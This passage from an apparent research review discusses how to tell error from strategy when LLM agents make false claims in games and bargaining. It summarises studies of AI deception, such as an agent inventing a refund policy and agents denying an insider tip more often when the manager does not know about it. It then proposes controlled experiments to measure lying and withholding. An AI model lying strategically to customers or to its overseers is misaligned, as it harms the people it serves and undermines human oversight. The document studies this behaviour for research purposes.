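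A single action often doesn't show how many steps of reasoning led to it, so *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) proposes games in which each action corresponds to exactly one depth of reasoning. It also compares models' actions with their written reasoning.

To analyse written explanations, researchers need to distinguish elimination from level-k reasoning. Wang, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests*, give coders a rule for doing so. In a beauty contest, players choose numbers up to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If a player says it makes no sense to play above 66, coders count this as elimination, because no possible average would justify a higher number. If a player says that others will average 50, so one shouldn't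 play above 34, coders don't count it, because the reasoning starts from a guess about what others will do. Researchers could apply the same rule to a model's reasoning.

A model may give a sophisticated answer without reasoning about the specific game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) argues that models retrieve a level of reasoning that suits the general kind of game and keep it throughout repeated play. None of these studies tests several rounds of elimination in a game where players choose both messages and actions.

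### Telling error from strategy

A language model that says something false may be mistaken. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) therefore counts a false statement as a lie only after checking that the agent knows the truth. For example, a customer service agent has a record showing that a customer is owed a refund, but is under private pressure to cut costs. If the agent refuses the refund by inventing a policy about opened packages, its claim contradicts the record.

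In *Trilemma*, 20 of the 41 agents that made false claims at the moderate level had first acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false. The other 21 had read a message that contradicted their claim, but may have overlooked or misjudged it. Comparing announcements with later actions, as in the sustainability game, also leaves doubt about whether an agent lied, because it might have changed its mind after the announcement.

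Researchers can test whether an agent's lie is strategic by varying what the listener knows, without relying on the agent's written reasoning. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), an agent trades on an inside tip, and its manager later asks whether it had one. With payoffs held neutral, the preference for denying it was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma, and 13 points higher in Qwen, when the manager didn't know about the tip. A plain mistake wouldn't depend on what the manager knew. A follow-up on how the wording affects the result was inconclusive.

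Researchers can also ask agents directly about their strategies and beliefs. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) has bargaining agents describe their strategy privately before each message, and *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) asks the chameleon during the game which secret word it suspects. The answers help researchers tell whether an agent is mistaken or is saying something it doesn't believe, but they may not reflect what drives the agent's choice.

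Another difficulty is that an agent may not pursue the payoffs that researchers write in its prompt. It may pursue something else, such as sounding helpful. Hasani Balyani and colleagues asked models which action each player would want. The reasoning models answered both parts of the question correctly in 41 of 45 cases, and the other models in 39 of 60. Even a model that understands the payoffs may not try to maximize them, so experimenters should also check that it takes an obviously better action when one is available.

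Models may also have seen a textbook game and its solution in training. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told models how many intervals the equilibrium has, only the reasoning models named any correct intervals. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84 to 99% of messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80%. The researchers then raised the number by two, although no equilibrium has that many intervals. Gemini still named a correct interval in 9 to 35% of messages, but every other model did so in at most 2%. GPT-5.5 may therefore have fitted a familiar pattern to whatever number it was given. Even Gemini might have used a formula it remembered.

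The scoring can also go wrong. The researchers' original program read "Interval 7" as the number 7, so it classified GPT-5.5 as using only two intervals in a case where 80% of its messages gave the exact seven-interval solution. They caught the mistake by checking the messages directly, which they now recommend for any experiment that relies on a fitted scoring program.

### An experiment with the two-type game

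The two-type game could fill several of these gaps, because its messages have fixed meanings and its predictions are definite. To test listeners, let a model play Column against a program playing Row. If Row is type U, the program proves it whenever it can, and if he is type D, it stays silent. Column knows the payoffs, p, and the probability q that Row has no proof, but not the program's plan. In a control condition, she also knows that a computer chose at random whether to reveal Row's type. The predicted replies to silence are:

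| | Literal Column | Column who always assumes the worst | Column who works out who would be silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **p = 1/2, q = 0** | L | R | R |
| **p = 1/2, q = 3/4** | L | R | L |
| **p = 1/2, silence chosen at random** | L | R | L |
| **p = 1/4, q = 0** | R | R | R |

If a model plays R at p = 1/2 when q is 0, it is sceptical of silence. If it then switches to L when q is 3/4, that would show it isn't just following a rule that silence is bad news. If it plays L when q is 0, the experimenter should ask what it expected each type to do, because it may have thought type U would stay silent too.

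An experimenter can test speakers by having a model play Row and telling it that Column believes any claim and infers nothing from silence. The model can say "I am type U", say "I am type D" or say nothing. The experimenter can vary the conflict of interest by changing g, the extra amount type D earns when Column plays L rather than R. In the original game, g is 2. If g is 0, type D has no reason to mislead Column, and if g is negative, he wants her to know his type.

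Suppose g is positive. At p = 1/4, only a lie helps type D, but at p = 1/2, staying silent helps him just as much as lying. An agent that pursues its payoff but dislikes lying should therefore withhold its type at p = 1/2. If it dislikes lying as much as losing c, it should lie at p = 1/4 only when g is above c. Repeating the test with an instruction not to lie would show whether agents that lied at p = 1/2 switch to silence.

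Several checks would help to separate strategy from error and recall:

1. After each message, ask a copy of the agent which type it is. If it gets this wrong, its false claim was an error.
2. Record the agent's action as well. A type D agent that plays U isn't maximizing its payoff.
3. Tell Row in some runs that Column already knows his type. Strategic lies should become rarer, but errors shouldn't.
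4. Rename everything and change the numbers. If Column gets 4 instead of 1 for matching type D, the threshold for playing L rises from 1/3 to 2/3, so a memorized answer for p = 1/2 can be wrong.

When messages are provable and q = 0, researchers could also score the four rounds of elimination separately. A model that gets the first three rounds right but doesn't respond to silence with R fails at the fourth round, as many people do.
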